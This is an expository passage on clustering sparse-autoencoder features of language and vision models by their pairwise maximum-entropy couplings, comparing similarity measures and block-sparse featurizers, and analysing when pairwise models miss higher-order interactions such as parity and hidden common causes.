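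They tested this on 1,416 hippocampal neurons, using the weighted sum with the largest variance. The second peak disappeared, and this one sum reduced the model's entropy by 8.4 bits, or about 5%. The model also predicted how often unusually large numbers of neurons would fire together, although it underestimated how often the population was almost silent. It poorly predicted the weighted sum with the next-largest variance, so one sum is not enough to describe the whole population. The improved model is also no longer pairwise, because a curve that isn't a parabola adds interactions among three or more units.

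## Grouping sparse autoencoder features by their couplings

Searching for energy minima can miss a group of rarely active features even when the couplings between them are clear. Clustering the features directly by their couplings avoids this problem. Bhalla and colleagues used this approach in April 2026 to group the features of their sparse autoencoders.

They were looking for features that together represent a manifold. Here, a manifold is the curve or surface that activation vectors trace out as a concept varies, such as a line for temperature or a circle for the days of the week. They model each activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds, one for each concept present. A token can therefore belong to several manifolds at once, so sorting tokens into groups would not separate the concepts. They sort the features instead, in four steps:

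1. Record which features are on for each token.
2. Fit the fields and couplings by pseudo-likelihood, using EBIC to choose the penalty.
3. Divide the features into groups by running a clustering method called Louvain on the absolute values of the couplings.
4. Keep only the groups whose activation values vary mainly along a few dimensions.

### What the signs of the couplings mean

The third step uses absolute values because features that share a manifold can have positive or negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three cases, which they call capture, shattering and dilution.

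In capture, a small fixed set of features serves as a coordinate system for the whole manifold. The features are all on whenever the concept is present, so their couplings are positive. In shattering, each feature covers its own patch of the manifold and only one is on at a time, so the couplings are negative. An example is a separate feature for each day of the week. In dilution, several overlapping features cover each patch. Features for the same patch have positive couplings, and features for distant patches have negative ones.

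The study summarizes the signs within a group G in a score called signed cohesion:

ρ(G) = average of sign(J_ab) over all pairs of features a and b in G

A captured manifold has a score near +1 and about as many features as dimensions. A shattered one has a score near −1 and many more features than dimensions. A large group with a score in between counts as diluted.

A coupling of zero adds nothing to the total but still counts as a pair, so missing data can move the score toward zero just as dilution does. Seven features that exclude each other have 21 negative couplings and a score of −1. If the penalty sets 16 of those couplings to zero, the score becomes −5/21, or about −0.24. A penalty easily removes negative couplings between rare features, as earlier calculations showed.

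Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. It requires the dictionary to contain k directions that exactly span the manifold's k dimensions, and the overlap between any two directions in the dictionary to be below 1/(2k − 1). For a three-dimensional manifold, the limit is a cosine similarity of 0.2. If the reconstruction is also accurate, an ideal decoder will use almost only those k features. A trained SAE has a much simpler encoder, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will too.

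SAE activations also can't be negative, which makes capture harder. A circle centred on the origin spans two dimensions, but non-negative sums of two directions cover less than half of it, so the SAE needs at least three features. If these three point in evenly spaced directions and the SAE uses the two nearest ones for each point on the circle, then either two of the three are on or none are.

This rule involves three units, and a pairwise model can't represent it. Suppose the concept is present on 1% of tokens and each pair of features is on together for a third of those tokens. A pairwise model that matches these rates has three positive couplings of about 0.97, so clustering would correctly group the features. But the model predicts that all three are on together for 0.29% of tokens, when this never happens, and that exactly two are on for 0.13% of tokens, when the true rate is 1%.

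### Finding groups with Louvain

Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced the Louvain method in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. They used it to find language communities among 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone network, and ran it on a web graph with more than a billion links. The coupling graph of an SAE with 32,768 features has at most 537 million links, so it is small enough for Louvain.

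Louvain looks for the grouping with the highest modularity:

Q = Σ_g [ W_g / W − (S_g / 2W)² ]

W is the sum of |J| over all pairs of features, and W_g is the part of that sum from pairs within group g. S_g is found by summing |J| between each member of g and all other features, then adding those totals together. The first term is the share of W that falls within the group. The second is the share expected if couplings were random but each feature kept the same total.

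Each feature starts in its own group. The Louvain algorithm goes through the features and moves each one to whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most, if any does. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single node, sums the weights of the links between groups and starts again. It stops when merging no longer raises Q.

The four-unit example from the energy landscape shows the drawback of using absolute values. Its two groups have internal couplings of 1, and the four couplings between them are −0.5. When absolute values are used, half of the link weight lies within the groups, the share expected by chance, so the correct grouping has Q = 0. Putting all four units in one group also gives Q = 0. If the couplings between the groups were −0.6, the single group would score higher than the correct grouping.

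Ignoring negative couplings would raise Q for the correct grouping to 0.5, but Louvain could then never find a shattered manifold. Using their absolute values lets Louvain find shattered manifolds, but it may also merge separate concepts that rarely occur together.

Maximizing modularity also tends to merge small groups in large networks. Merging two groups raises Q whenever the total link weight between them exceeds S₁S₂/2W. For two groups of seven features in a dictionary of 32,768, if each feature's total link weight equals the dictionary average, this threshold is 0.15% of one feature's total. A single weak accidental coupling could exceed it, so the result depends heavily on how well the penalty removes such couplings.

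Maximizing modularity finds groups even in completely random networks, so finding groups this way doesn't show that they are real. In *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2023), a retrospective with the same main title as their original article, Louvain's developers noted that people often treat finding communities and maximizing modularity as the same thing, despite modularity's limitations.

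Another defect, specific to Louvain, is that a feature linking two halves of a group can move to a different group and leave the halves with no link between them. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their alternative, the Leiden algorithm, can split groups before merging each one into a single node, and they prove that its groups are always connected. It was also faster in their tests.

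### Checking the groups' dimensions

The last step returns to the activation values and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to those of each group. PCA finds the direction in which the values vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the features share a low-dimensional manifold, the first few components should account for most of the variance, and the variance per component should then drop sharply. Bhalla and colleagues look for this drop but give no numerical cutoff.

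The check works better for captured manifolds than for shattered ones. Suppose seven features for the days of the week are equally common, equally strong and never active together. Their activation values then vary about equally in all seven dimensions, so there is no drop. The analysis can reveal the circle only if it also uses the features' directions in activation space.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of displaying the groups for days and colours. The shape was clearest when they projected the original activation vectors onto the space spanned by the group's directions. But almost any projection of a smooth curve is also smooth, so a smooth picture is weak evidence that the features belong together. Comparing the picture with the same projection for randomly chosen features would be a stronger test.

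### A test on artificial data

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known structure. They built 48 manifolds, six each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space and rescaled it so that large shapes would not dominate training. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on 2 million of these points, with k ranging from 3 to 25.

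To measure capture, they selected about as many features as a manifold has dimensions and checked how well those features alone reconstructed it. Reconstruction was best near k = 4, but the couplings formed the clearest blocks at k of about 8 to 16, and those blocks matched the true manifolds. The blocks were weak at lower k, where different manifolds shared features, and fragmented at higher k, where redundant features split them.

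The dimensions of the manifolds may explain this. The manifolds average about 2.6 dimensions, so four of them need about 10.5 coordinates, which is within the range where the couplings worked best. Nobody knows how many coordinates a token needs in a real language model, so this can't guide the choice of k there.

The artificial data were also easier than real activations. The dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to only 126, so they could fit into 128 dimensions without superposition. The manifolds were chosen at random, so no concepts tended to occur together. Yet the main reason to fit a pairwise model is to distinguish features that share a manifold from those whose concepts merely occur in the same text.

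In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a harder test with 128 concepts in 128 dimensions, half of them straight lines and half curved. In one dataset the concepts occurred independently, and in another some tended to occur together. The researchers trained an SAE, grouped its features in two ways and measured how much of each concept's variance the best match explained.

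Single features explained 36% in both datasets. Groups from ValuePCA explained 60% when concepts were independent but only 41% when they were correlated. Groups based on partial correlations did better, at 65% and 59% respectively. A partial correlation is the correlation between two features after a linear adjustment for all the others, which makes it a simpler analogue of the coupling. The smaller drop with partial correlations suggests that adjusting for other features helps separate concepts that occur together.

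These scores don't include a fitted pairwise model. Jerpelea and Ananthram do report trying "Ising-style coupling analysis", among other methods, on SAEs they had trained on vision models, without much success. They give no details, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the SAEs caused the poor results.

### The test on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the pipeline to layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, with an average of 64 active per token. They had trained the SAE on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text dataset, and the SAE explained about 86% of the variance in the activation vectors.

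The researchers already knew what some of the manifolds looked like, because they had mapped nine concepts using labelled prompts. For temperature, for example, they used 150 versions of a sentence giving the day's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and for colours they used about 900 colour codes. The pipeline did not use the labels, but it put features for temperature, colours and political bias into separate groups. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text.

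These successes show that the pipeline can find meaningful groups in a real language model, but not how often it does, because the study reports neither a recovery rate nor the results for the other six concepts. They also don't show whether the same groups would appear in held-out activations.

Bhalla and colleagues call recovering manifolds after training "possible but unreliable". Real SAEs mostly show dilution, in which each concept has many partly redundant features. According to the researchers' analysis, capture and shattering produce clear groups in the absolute couplings, but dilution does not. Some features also respond to more than one concept, which further blurs the boundaries between groups. The researchers therefore consider the PCA check necessary. It can reject a bad group, but it can't restore a manifold that Louvain has split or merged with another.

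### Comparing the couplings with simpler measures

Fitting couplings is expensive, so it is worth asking whether a simpler measure of similarity would do as well. Bhalla and colleagues compared five:

- the cosine similarity between the features' directions
- conditional co-activation, or how often one feature is on when the other is
- the correlation between activation values
- pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two features fire together than expected by chance
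- the couplings of the pairwise model

One test compared similarity measures on the three most important features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), looking for high similarity within concepts and low similarity between them. The couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and the correlation between activation values failed to separate them.

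The test covers only nine features, which form 36 pairs, nine within concepts and 27 between them. The researchers judged the result from pictures of the similarity matrices. They had also chosen the features using labelled data, whereas a real search has to find them among thousands of others.

The next table compares several measures on isolated pairs of features. Features A and B are from the earlier example, and each rare feature is on for one token in 512. The correlation is between on/off states. Normalized mutual information is the mutual information divided by the entropy of one feature.

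| Measure | A and B | Rare pair, together 7 times as often as chance | Rare pair, never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-activation | 0.60 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information (bits) | 1.58 | 2.81 | −∞ |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.012 | −0.002 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Coupling | 0.65 | 0.49 | −∞ |

For an isolated pair of rare features, the coupling is close to a quarter of the pointwise mutual information (using natural logarithms), so it tells us almost nothing more until the model includes other features. The couplings separated the nine features more clearly than pointwise mutual information did. This may be because the couplings adjust for other features, or because the penalty removes couplings based on very little data.

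Conditional co-activation takes much less computation. A token with 64 active features adds to the counts of only 2,016 pairs, and one pass through the text is enough. But the method has two weaknesses that are easy to miss in a test with nine features.

Conditional probability makes very common features look related to every other feature. A feature that is on for 30% of all tokens will also be on for about 30% of the tokens where any unrelated feature is on. That value of 0.3 is far higher than the 0.014 for a pair of rare features that fire together seven times as often as chance would predict.

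This measure also barely distinguishes mutual exclusion from no relation, since its value is 0 for two features that never fire together and 0.002 for two unrelated rare features. It separated the three day features from the others, so those three probably fire together at least sometimes, as one would expect under dilution.

A pairwise model should therefore help most with indirect links and mutual exclusion, but the nine-feature comparison shows no advantage over conditional co-activation. The partial correlations in Jerpelea and Ananthram's test are better evidence that adjusting for other features helps. Detecting exclusion between rare features takes millions of tokens, so a fit with less data may not be worth the effort.

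### Groups from shared information and shared text

Two months later, some of the same researchers chose a measure that needs less computation. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict what a language model would learn from preference data, which pair a preferred response with a rejected one. They grouped SAE features because single features were often too narrow to describe a behaviour.

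They recorded whether each feature fired, calculated normalized mutual information for pairs of features, and kept the top 1% of pairs as links. They then used the Leiden algorithm to group the linked features and dropped groups with fewer than four features, which left 814 groups.

Mutual information is never negative, so, like absolute couplings, it does not distinguish joint firing from exclusion. But rare features that exclude each other have very low mutual information, so the top 1% of pairs are probably almost all features that fire together. Using these pairs is reasonable for finding broad behaviours, but it would miss a shattered manifold.

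One version of the pipeline predicted which groups of features would become more or less active in the model's responses after training, and its predictions explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes. This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't show that mutual information forms better groups than couplings would.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already used joint firing to look for much larger groups. They studied an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran it on 50,000 documents. They counted a feature as on if its activation exceeded 1, and two features as firing together if both were on somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

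Counting co-activations over blocks of tokens, rather than single tokens, changes which features are grouped together. For example, a shop's opening hours might list every day from Monday to Friday. Features for the five days would exclude each other on individual tokens but fire together in the block. Longer blocks can therefore group features that split up a single manifold, without using negative couplings, but they also group unrelated features that are common in the same kind of document.

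Li and colleagues tried five measures. For features A and B, with each token standing in for a block, they give:

| Measure | Calculation | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | both on ÷ at least one on | 12/28 = 0.43 |
| Dice score | 2 × both on ÷ sum of the two counts | 24/40 = 0.60 |
| Overlap coefficient | both on ÷ the smaller count | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Simple matching | same state ÷ all tokens | 84/100 = 0.84 |
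| Phi coefficient | correlation between on/off states | 0.50 |

Simple matching is a poor choice for sparse features, because nearly all tokens count as matches. Two unrelated features that are each on for one token in 512 have a score of 0.996.

Li and colleagues divided the features into two or three large groups, which they call lobes. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

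They then tested whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They compared the lobes with clusters based only on direction, and trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. The phi coefficient gave the best match in both tests, with results 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance. With about 16,000 features, even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations above chance, so these figures show that a relationship exists but not how strong it is.

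This may not contradict the Llama study, in which directions failed to identify the groups, because the scales are very different. Features for code may share a general direction that separates them from features for English, but that direction would do little to identify which three code features represent one concept. Bhalla and colleagues also point out that features that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and that features for distant patches of a shattered manifold need not point in similar directions. Directions do work in some cases, and Engels and colleagues used them to find the circle of weekdays.

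Another way to group features is to compare the words around their activations. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) did this for 2,048 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they built a network of the tokens that appeared together near its strong activations, then grouped features with similar networks. They checked the groups against simple labels, such as whether a feature's tokens were mainly letters or symbols.

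On average, 76% of the features in a group shared its most common label. Grouping by direction gave 75%, and comparing lists of frequent tokens gave 85%. The labels came from those same lists, which favours the token-list method, but elaborate groupings should still be compared with simple ones.

### Learning the groups during training

All these methods try to reassemble concepts that an SAE has already split up. In its account of the Llama study, Goodfire writes that it doubts this is the most efficient approach and is developing alternatives. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these, the block-sparse featurizer, which learns groups of directions from the start.

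A block-sparse featurizer has a dictionary of blocks, each containing b directions. It reconstructs an activation vector as

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coordinates. In the simplest version, the featurizer calculates the length of every z_g, keeps the k longest and sets all the others to zero. A block is therefore on or off as a whole. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the method to robots, explains that if the featurizer could select coordinates individually, the block would break up into ordinary features.

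The length of z_g measures how strongly a concept is present, and the direction of z_g gives the position on the manifold. Because the coordinates can be negative, a block of two directions can represent a whole circle, while ordinary SAE features need at least three to do so.

Fel and colleagues built two other versions. One keeps the directions in each block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The other shortens every block by a set amount, which turns off the shortest ones, instead of keeping a fixed number of blocks.

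On artificial sums of manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of a manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The SAE could use its best set of directions, equal in number to those in one block, according to *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a July 2026 post on the same work by Fel, Kowal and Byun. But they did not regroup the SAE's features using couplings, so the comparison doesn't show how much better blocks are than the full pipeline.

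In Jerpelea and Ananthram's test, their block-sparse featurizer explained 77% of the variance whether or not concepts occurred together. Groups based on partial correlations explained 65% when concepts were independent and 59% when they were correlated. However, Jerpelea and Ananthram matched the number of active blocks to the true number of concepts, which would be impossible with a real network.

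Blocks also give a shorter description of each activation vector. Specifying which 64 of a dictionary's 32,768 directions are on takes about 664 bits. If the directions form 8,192 blocks of four and the 64 active ones fill 16 blocks, specifying those blocks takes about 164 bits. The full description also has to include the coordinates, the reconstruction error and a share of the dictionary.

Fel and colleagues calculated this total for DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, at a fixed level of accuracy. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions were best. Even when they allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three, measured as the block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. These are averages for a vision model, and concepts in a language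 model may have a different number of dimensions.

The clearest example of a reunited manifold comes from InceptionV1, an older vision model. Earlier work had found neurons that each respond to curves at certain angles, and later work found SAE features that fill gaps between those angles. A single block covered every angle. It also contained patterns that repeat every 180 degrees and every 120 degrees, which explains why some of the original neurons respond equally to a curve and its reverse.

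Learning blocks still leaves some need for grouping. Researchers have to set the block size in advance, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks of three directions merged as many as three unrelated linear concepts. Their attempts to mix block sizes failed because once a block had learned a concept, training could not move it to a better-fitting block.

Some curved manifolds also split between two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as concepts, and the ones that split changed between training runs. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced this splitting by adding a rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active at the same time. In their test with correlated concepts, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

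In the real vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most concepts were spread over several blocks, and an effect appeared only when quite a few blocks were removed at once. Researchers would still need a way to find which blocks belong together, and a pairwise model of the blocks' on/off states is one candidate.

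## What a pairwise energy can and cannot represent

A pairwise model has no energy terms for three or more units, but it still predicts how often three or more units are active together. Take three units with zero fields and a coupling of 0.5 between each pair. The model predicts that all three are active 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they were independent, because each active unit makes the others more likely to be active.

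A pairwise model can't change how often three features fire together while their firing rates and pair rates stay the same. That requires a higher-order interaction, which is a separate energy term such as one proportional to s₁s₂s₃. Frequent joint firing in a large group of features is therefore evidence against a pairwise model only if the group fires together more or less often than the pairwise model predicts.

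### A hierarchy of models

Schneidman, Still and colleagues, in *Network information and connected correlations*, place the pairwise model in a series. For N units, let P_K be the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the joint firing rates of all sets of up to K units. P₁ treats the units as independent, P₂ is the pairwise model and P_N is the true distribution. Each step adds constraints, so the entropies can only fall:

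S₁ ≥ S₂ ≥ … ≥ S_N

The total fall, S₁ − S_N, is the multi-information, which counts dependence of every order. The share of it due to pairs is

(S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S_N)

For two units this share is always 100%. Three units have eight pattern probabilities that must add to one, which leaves seven free numbers. The three firing rates and three pair rates fix six of these, leaving only the rate at which all three units fire together.

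The sum of the mutual information over all pairs can be larger or smaller than S₁ − S₂. In the two examples here, the pairwise share is 100%, so S₁ − S₂ equals the multi-information. If three units are always in the same state and are on half the time, each pair has 1 bit of mutual information, for a total of 3 bits, but the multi-information is 2 bits. Now suppose a unit is on exactly when two independent inputs are both on, and each input is on half the time. The unit has 0.31 bits of mutual information with each input, and the inputs have none with each other, for a total of 0.62 bits, but the multi-information is 0.81 bits.

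It may seem odd that this second rule, a logical AND, needs no three-unit term. Merchan and Nemenman (2015), in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, write out the pair terms that produce it. They amount to an energy of

−c s₃(s₁ + s₂ − 1)

with a very large c. The bracket is positive only when both inputs are on, so the output has the lower energy in the correct state. Multiplied out, the expression contains only single units and pairs. Some further terms in s₁ and s₂ alone keep the inputs independent.

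A feature that fires exactly when two others do is therefore within reach of a pairwise model.

The pairwise maximum-entropy approach allows any number of interactions but assumes that each one is simple. *From statistical mechanics to information theory* (2010) contrasts this with Bayesian network reconstruction, which assumes few interactions but lets each be arbitrarily complex.

### Parity

Parity is the worst case for this bet. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each on half the time, and let

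s₃ = s₁s₂

Unit 3 is on exactly when the other two match. All three units are on together a quarter of the time, and each unit is on alone a quarter of the time. This is the a = 1 distribution from the earlier example of three units with identical pair measurements.

As in that example, the pairwise fit gives all eight patterns equal probability, so every field and coupling is zero. S₁ and S₂ are both 3 bits, and the true entropy is 2 bits. The multi-information is therefore 1 bit, and the pairwise share is 0%.

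Any two of these units determine the third, but their couplings would be zero regardless of the amount of data, so clustering by coupling would leave them unconnected. Bhalla and colleagues interpret a zero coupling as conditional independence. That interpretation also fails here, because s₁ determines s₂ once s₃ is known.

But parity is completely invisible to pairs only when the units are on half the time, and SAE features are almost never that active. Suppose each input is independently on for 1% of tokens, and unit 3 is on when exactly one of them is. This is parity with the states of unit 3 swapped, which doesn't change the entropies. Both inputs are on for only one token in 10,000. On all the others, the rule gives the same result as "at least one input is on", which pairs can represent, so the pairwise share rises from 0% to 98%.

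For sparse features, I would therefore worry less about perfectly hidden parity than about rules that pairs represent only approximately.

### A common cause

Suppose a topic is present on 10% of tokens. When it is present, three features fire independently, each with probability 0.5. Otherwise each fires with probability 0.01. A particular pattern with n features on has probability

0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.01ⁿ × 0.99³⁻ⁿ

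For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives p₀ = 0.8858, p₁ = 0.0213, p₂ = 0.0126 and p₃ = 0.0125. In 0/1 coding, with "all off" as the reference, the terms in the log-probability are:

single-feature term = ln(p₁/p₀) = −3.7

pair term = ln(p₂p₀/p₁²) = +3.2

triple term = ln(p₃p₁³/(p₂³p₀)) = −2.7

The triple term is negative because once one feature is active, a second adds little information about the topic. A feature is on for 2.4% of the tokens where the other two are off, 37% of those where only a particular one of them is on, and 50% of those where both are on. The first of the other two multiplies the odds by about 25, and the second by only 1.7.

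In a pairwise model with equal couplings, each active neighbour must multiply the odds that a feature is on by the same factor. The best-fitting factor is 9, which corresponds to a 0/1 coupling of 2.2. The probability that a feature is on is then 2.9% with no active neighbours, 21% with one and 71% with two. The model predicts that all three features are on for 1.8% of tokens, which is above the true rate of 1.25% but closer to it than the 0.02% expected if the features were independent.

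Its pairwise share is 93%, even though the triple term is nearly as large as the pair terms. A large energy term can have little effect on the distribution when it applies only to patterns that would be rare without it. The pairwise model's error is harmless for grouping here because all three fitted couplings are strongly positive.

The energy landscape is less reliable. The pattern with all three features on is a local minimum in the fitted model but not in the true distribution, where it is very slightly less likely than each pattern with two features on.

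The rule that 0/1 couplings are four times as large as +1/−1 couplings holds only for a purely pairwise energy. In +1/−1 coding, the triple term is an eighth as large, −0.34, and each coupling in the full model is 0.46. Four times that coupling is 1.9, but the 0/1 coupling is 3.2, because a +1/−1 coupling averages over the third feature's two states.

### Exactly k units on

The rule that exactly k of N units are on involves every unit at once, but it is the limit of a purely pairwise energy. With 0/1 states, the penalty

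E = c(Σ x_i − k)²

is zero when k units are on and positive otherwise. Since x_i² = x_i, squaring the bracket gives only single-unit terms, pair terms and a constant. The 0/1 coupling is −2c for every pair, and the field is (2k − 1)c for every unit. As c grows, the probability of any other number of active units goes to zero.

The variance of the number of active units depends only on the firing rates and pair rates. If exactly k units are active in every sample, this variance is zero, so any distribution with the same firing rates and pair rates must also have exactly k active units in every sample.

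The penalty has to be large because there are many more patterns with k + 1 units on than with k. With 512 units and k = 4, there are about 102 patterns with five units on for every pattern with four. At c = 5, five active units would still be about 0.7 times as common as four, and c = 10 reduces that ratio to 0.005. In +1/−1 coding, c = 10 gives all 130,816 pairs a coupling of −5. An L1 penalty would strongly shrink these couplings, so a regularized fit to a TopK SAE will not reproduce the rule exactly.

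When units are interchangeable, any pairwise energy is a parabola in the number n of active units, since n active units form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The exactly-k rule requires a single minimum, which a parabola can have. Parity requires low energy at n = 1 and 3 and high energy at n = 0 and 2, which no parabola can fit. Nor can a parabola fit the three SAE features that cover a circle, which require low energy at n = 0 and 2 and high energy at n = 1 and 3.

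The table gives the entropies of these three-unit examples in bits.

| Rule | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | Pairwise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, inputs on half the time | 3.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 | 0% |
| Circle features, two on for 1% of tokens and none otherwise | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Common cause | 0.970 | 0.838 | 0.828 | 93% |
| Parity, inputs on 1% of the time | 0.302 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 98% |
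| AND, inputs on half the time | 2.811 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 100% |
| Exactly one of three on | 2.755 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 100% |

### Pairs can hide the rules that produced them

A high pairwise share means that pairs describe the distribution well, even if the system doesn't work through pairwise rules. Merchan and Nemenman give an example built from exclusive-or (XOR) gates, in which a unit is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Unit 3 is unit 1 XOR unit 2, and unit 4 is unit 2 XOR unit 3. Unit 4 therefore always equals unit 1, which a single pair term can represent exactly. If unit 5 is unit 2 XOR unit 4, it always equals unit 3. The network then has three gates and 3 bits of multi-information, and pairs account for 2 of those bits. If the network keeps growing this way, all but one of its gates have an exact pairwise equivalent.

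Merchan and Nemenman also fitted pairwise models to thousands of random networks of up to 22 units that had only three-unit or only four-unit interactions. The divergence from the true distribution almost never exceeded 0.3 bits per unit and was largest at intermediate entropies. It fell to about 0.07 bits for three-unit interactions and 0.04 for four-unit ones when the networks were so constrained that their entropy was about 0.25 bits per unit. At a given entropy, stronger and denser interactions made the pairwise fit better. They attribute this to constrained networks having few likely patterns, so that many pairs are strongly correlated by chance and pairwise terms can approximate the effect of the actual interactions.

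This result doesn't carry over directly to SAE features. Their entropy is even lower, at about 0.02 bits for a feature that is on for one token in 512, but that is mostly because they fire rarely, not because there are strong constraints between them.

### Units left out of the fit

The common-cause example becomes purely pairwise if the topic is included as a fourth unit. The topic then has a 0/1 coupling of ln 99 ≈ 4.6 with each feature, and the features have no couplings with each other. Leaving the topic out creates all three pair terms and the triple term among the features.

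The general calculation is short. Suppose the full model is pairwise and unit u is missing from the data. The probability of a pattern of the remaining units is the sum over the two states of u, so their energy gains the term

−ln[2 cosh(h_u + Σ J_iu s_i)]

This is a nonlinear function of a sum, so expanding it generally gives products of the units that were coupled to u, up to the product of all of them. Three neighbours are enough for a triple term, as Carcamo and Lynn also showed with their method for removing units. If h_u is zero, the function is symmetric and products of odd numbers of units vanish, so the first higher-order term involves four units.

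Pair terms represent the exactly-k rule without error when all the units are observed, but observing only some of them can introduce higher-order terms. For example, with 512 interchangeable units and k = 4, the distribution over any three units has pair terms of −0.29 and a small triple term of −0.12, in 0/1 coding.

Unobserved units can create either three-unit or pairwise interactions among the observed ones. In one example from Schneidman and colleagues, a hidden unit switched three others between an AND rule and pairwise links. This produced a three-unit interaction among them, but switching them between AND and OR did not. In a network with only three-unit interactions, hiding a unit produced pairwise interactions among the rest.

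Porta Mana, Rostami and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum-entropy and representative samples of neuronal activity*, argue that the usual way of fitting such models is flawed because it treats the recorded neurons as isolated, when they are a sample from a larger population. The alternative is to find the maximum-entropy distribution for the whole population and then work out what it implies for the sample.

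Porta Mana and colleagues compared the two distributions using averages from about 200 neurons in the motor cortex of a macaque, assuming a full population of 10,000. Both distributions matched the same average activity and pair activity, but they peaked in different places and gave different probabilities that around half the sample would be active. This version of the method uses only averages over all neurons and all pairs. Porta Mana and colleagues leave open how to extend it to a separate coupling for each pair, so it can't yet replace the models researchers fit to features.

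The problem matters for SAEs because their dictionaries are so large. Modeling only 500 of 32,768 features in effect assumes that the other 32,268 don't exist. Topic features and dense features are the most likely common causes, which is another reason to keep them in the fit. If three features fire together more or less often than the pairwise model predicts, a natural first check is to add any missing topic or dense features and refit. But some causes may have no feature, and in that case even a model of the whole dictionary will need higher-order terms.

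### Logistic neurons and rectified units

A related result concerns one unit and its inputs. Lynn (2025), in *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity*, asked what a neuron would compute if its output y depended on each input separately, with no assumptions about combinations. Inputs and output are 0 or 1. The constraints are how often y is on and how often it is on together with each input. Maximizing the entropy of y given the inputs leads to

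P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ w_i x_i))

This is a logistic neuron, and its formula is the same as the conditional probability of one unit given the others in a pairwise model. But Lynn takes the distribution of the inputs from the data, so the inputs can depend on each other in any way.

Lynn concludes that other artificial neurons, including rectified ones, must imply higher-order dependence. For example, suppose a unit fires with probability 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 when none, one or both of its two inputs are active. Each active input adds 0.3 to the probability, but the log-odds are −2.20, −0.41 and 0.85, so the first active input raises them by 1.79 and the second by only 1.25. Matching these log-odds requires a product term, w₁₂x₁x₂, with w₁₂ = −0.54. Whether inputs interact therefore depends on the scale used to measure their effects, and a maximum-entropy model uses log-odds.

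On/off patterns in ReLU networks need not be far from pairwise. Lynn's argument treats the rectified function as a firing probability, whereas a ReLU in an artificial network is deterministic and outputs a number. If we count it as on when its output is above zero, it is on exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs plus its offset is positive. With on/off inputs, this is a logistic neuron in the limit of very large weights, and it has no higher-order terms. Higher-order terms can still appear if the inputs have continuous values and the model records only whether each is on, because the weighted sum then varies between tokens with the same on/off inputs.

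The result also concerns how a unit depends on its inputs, while a pairwise model of SAE features describes how units relate to each other. Features computed from the same activation vector share inputs, and these inputs are common causes that the model leaves out. In the topic example, each feature is a logistic function of the topic, but the energy over the features alone still has a triple term.

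Lynn found that direct dependencies explained over 90% of the entropy of a typical neuron in the mouse hippocampus and predicted nearly all the measured joint firing of an output with two, three or four inputs. The study appeared in Nature Physics in 2026 (Scientific Frontline, *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission*, 2026). Soon afterwards, Safaai and Sabatini objected in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) that a good fit of this kind can't rule out interactions between inputs.

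Their main example resembles the rare parity case. A simulated neuron had eight inputs in four pairs, and each pair affected the neuron only when exactly one input in the pair was on. When both inputs of a pair were on together only 0.5% of the time, a model without interactions captured 91% of the information that the inputs carried about the output. When all input patterns were equally common, such a model captured almost none, although the neuron's rule hadn't changed. In the first case, the model also predicted joint firing rates almost perfectly, so accurate triple rates don't establish what the underlying rule is either.

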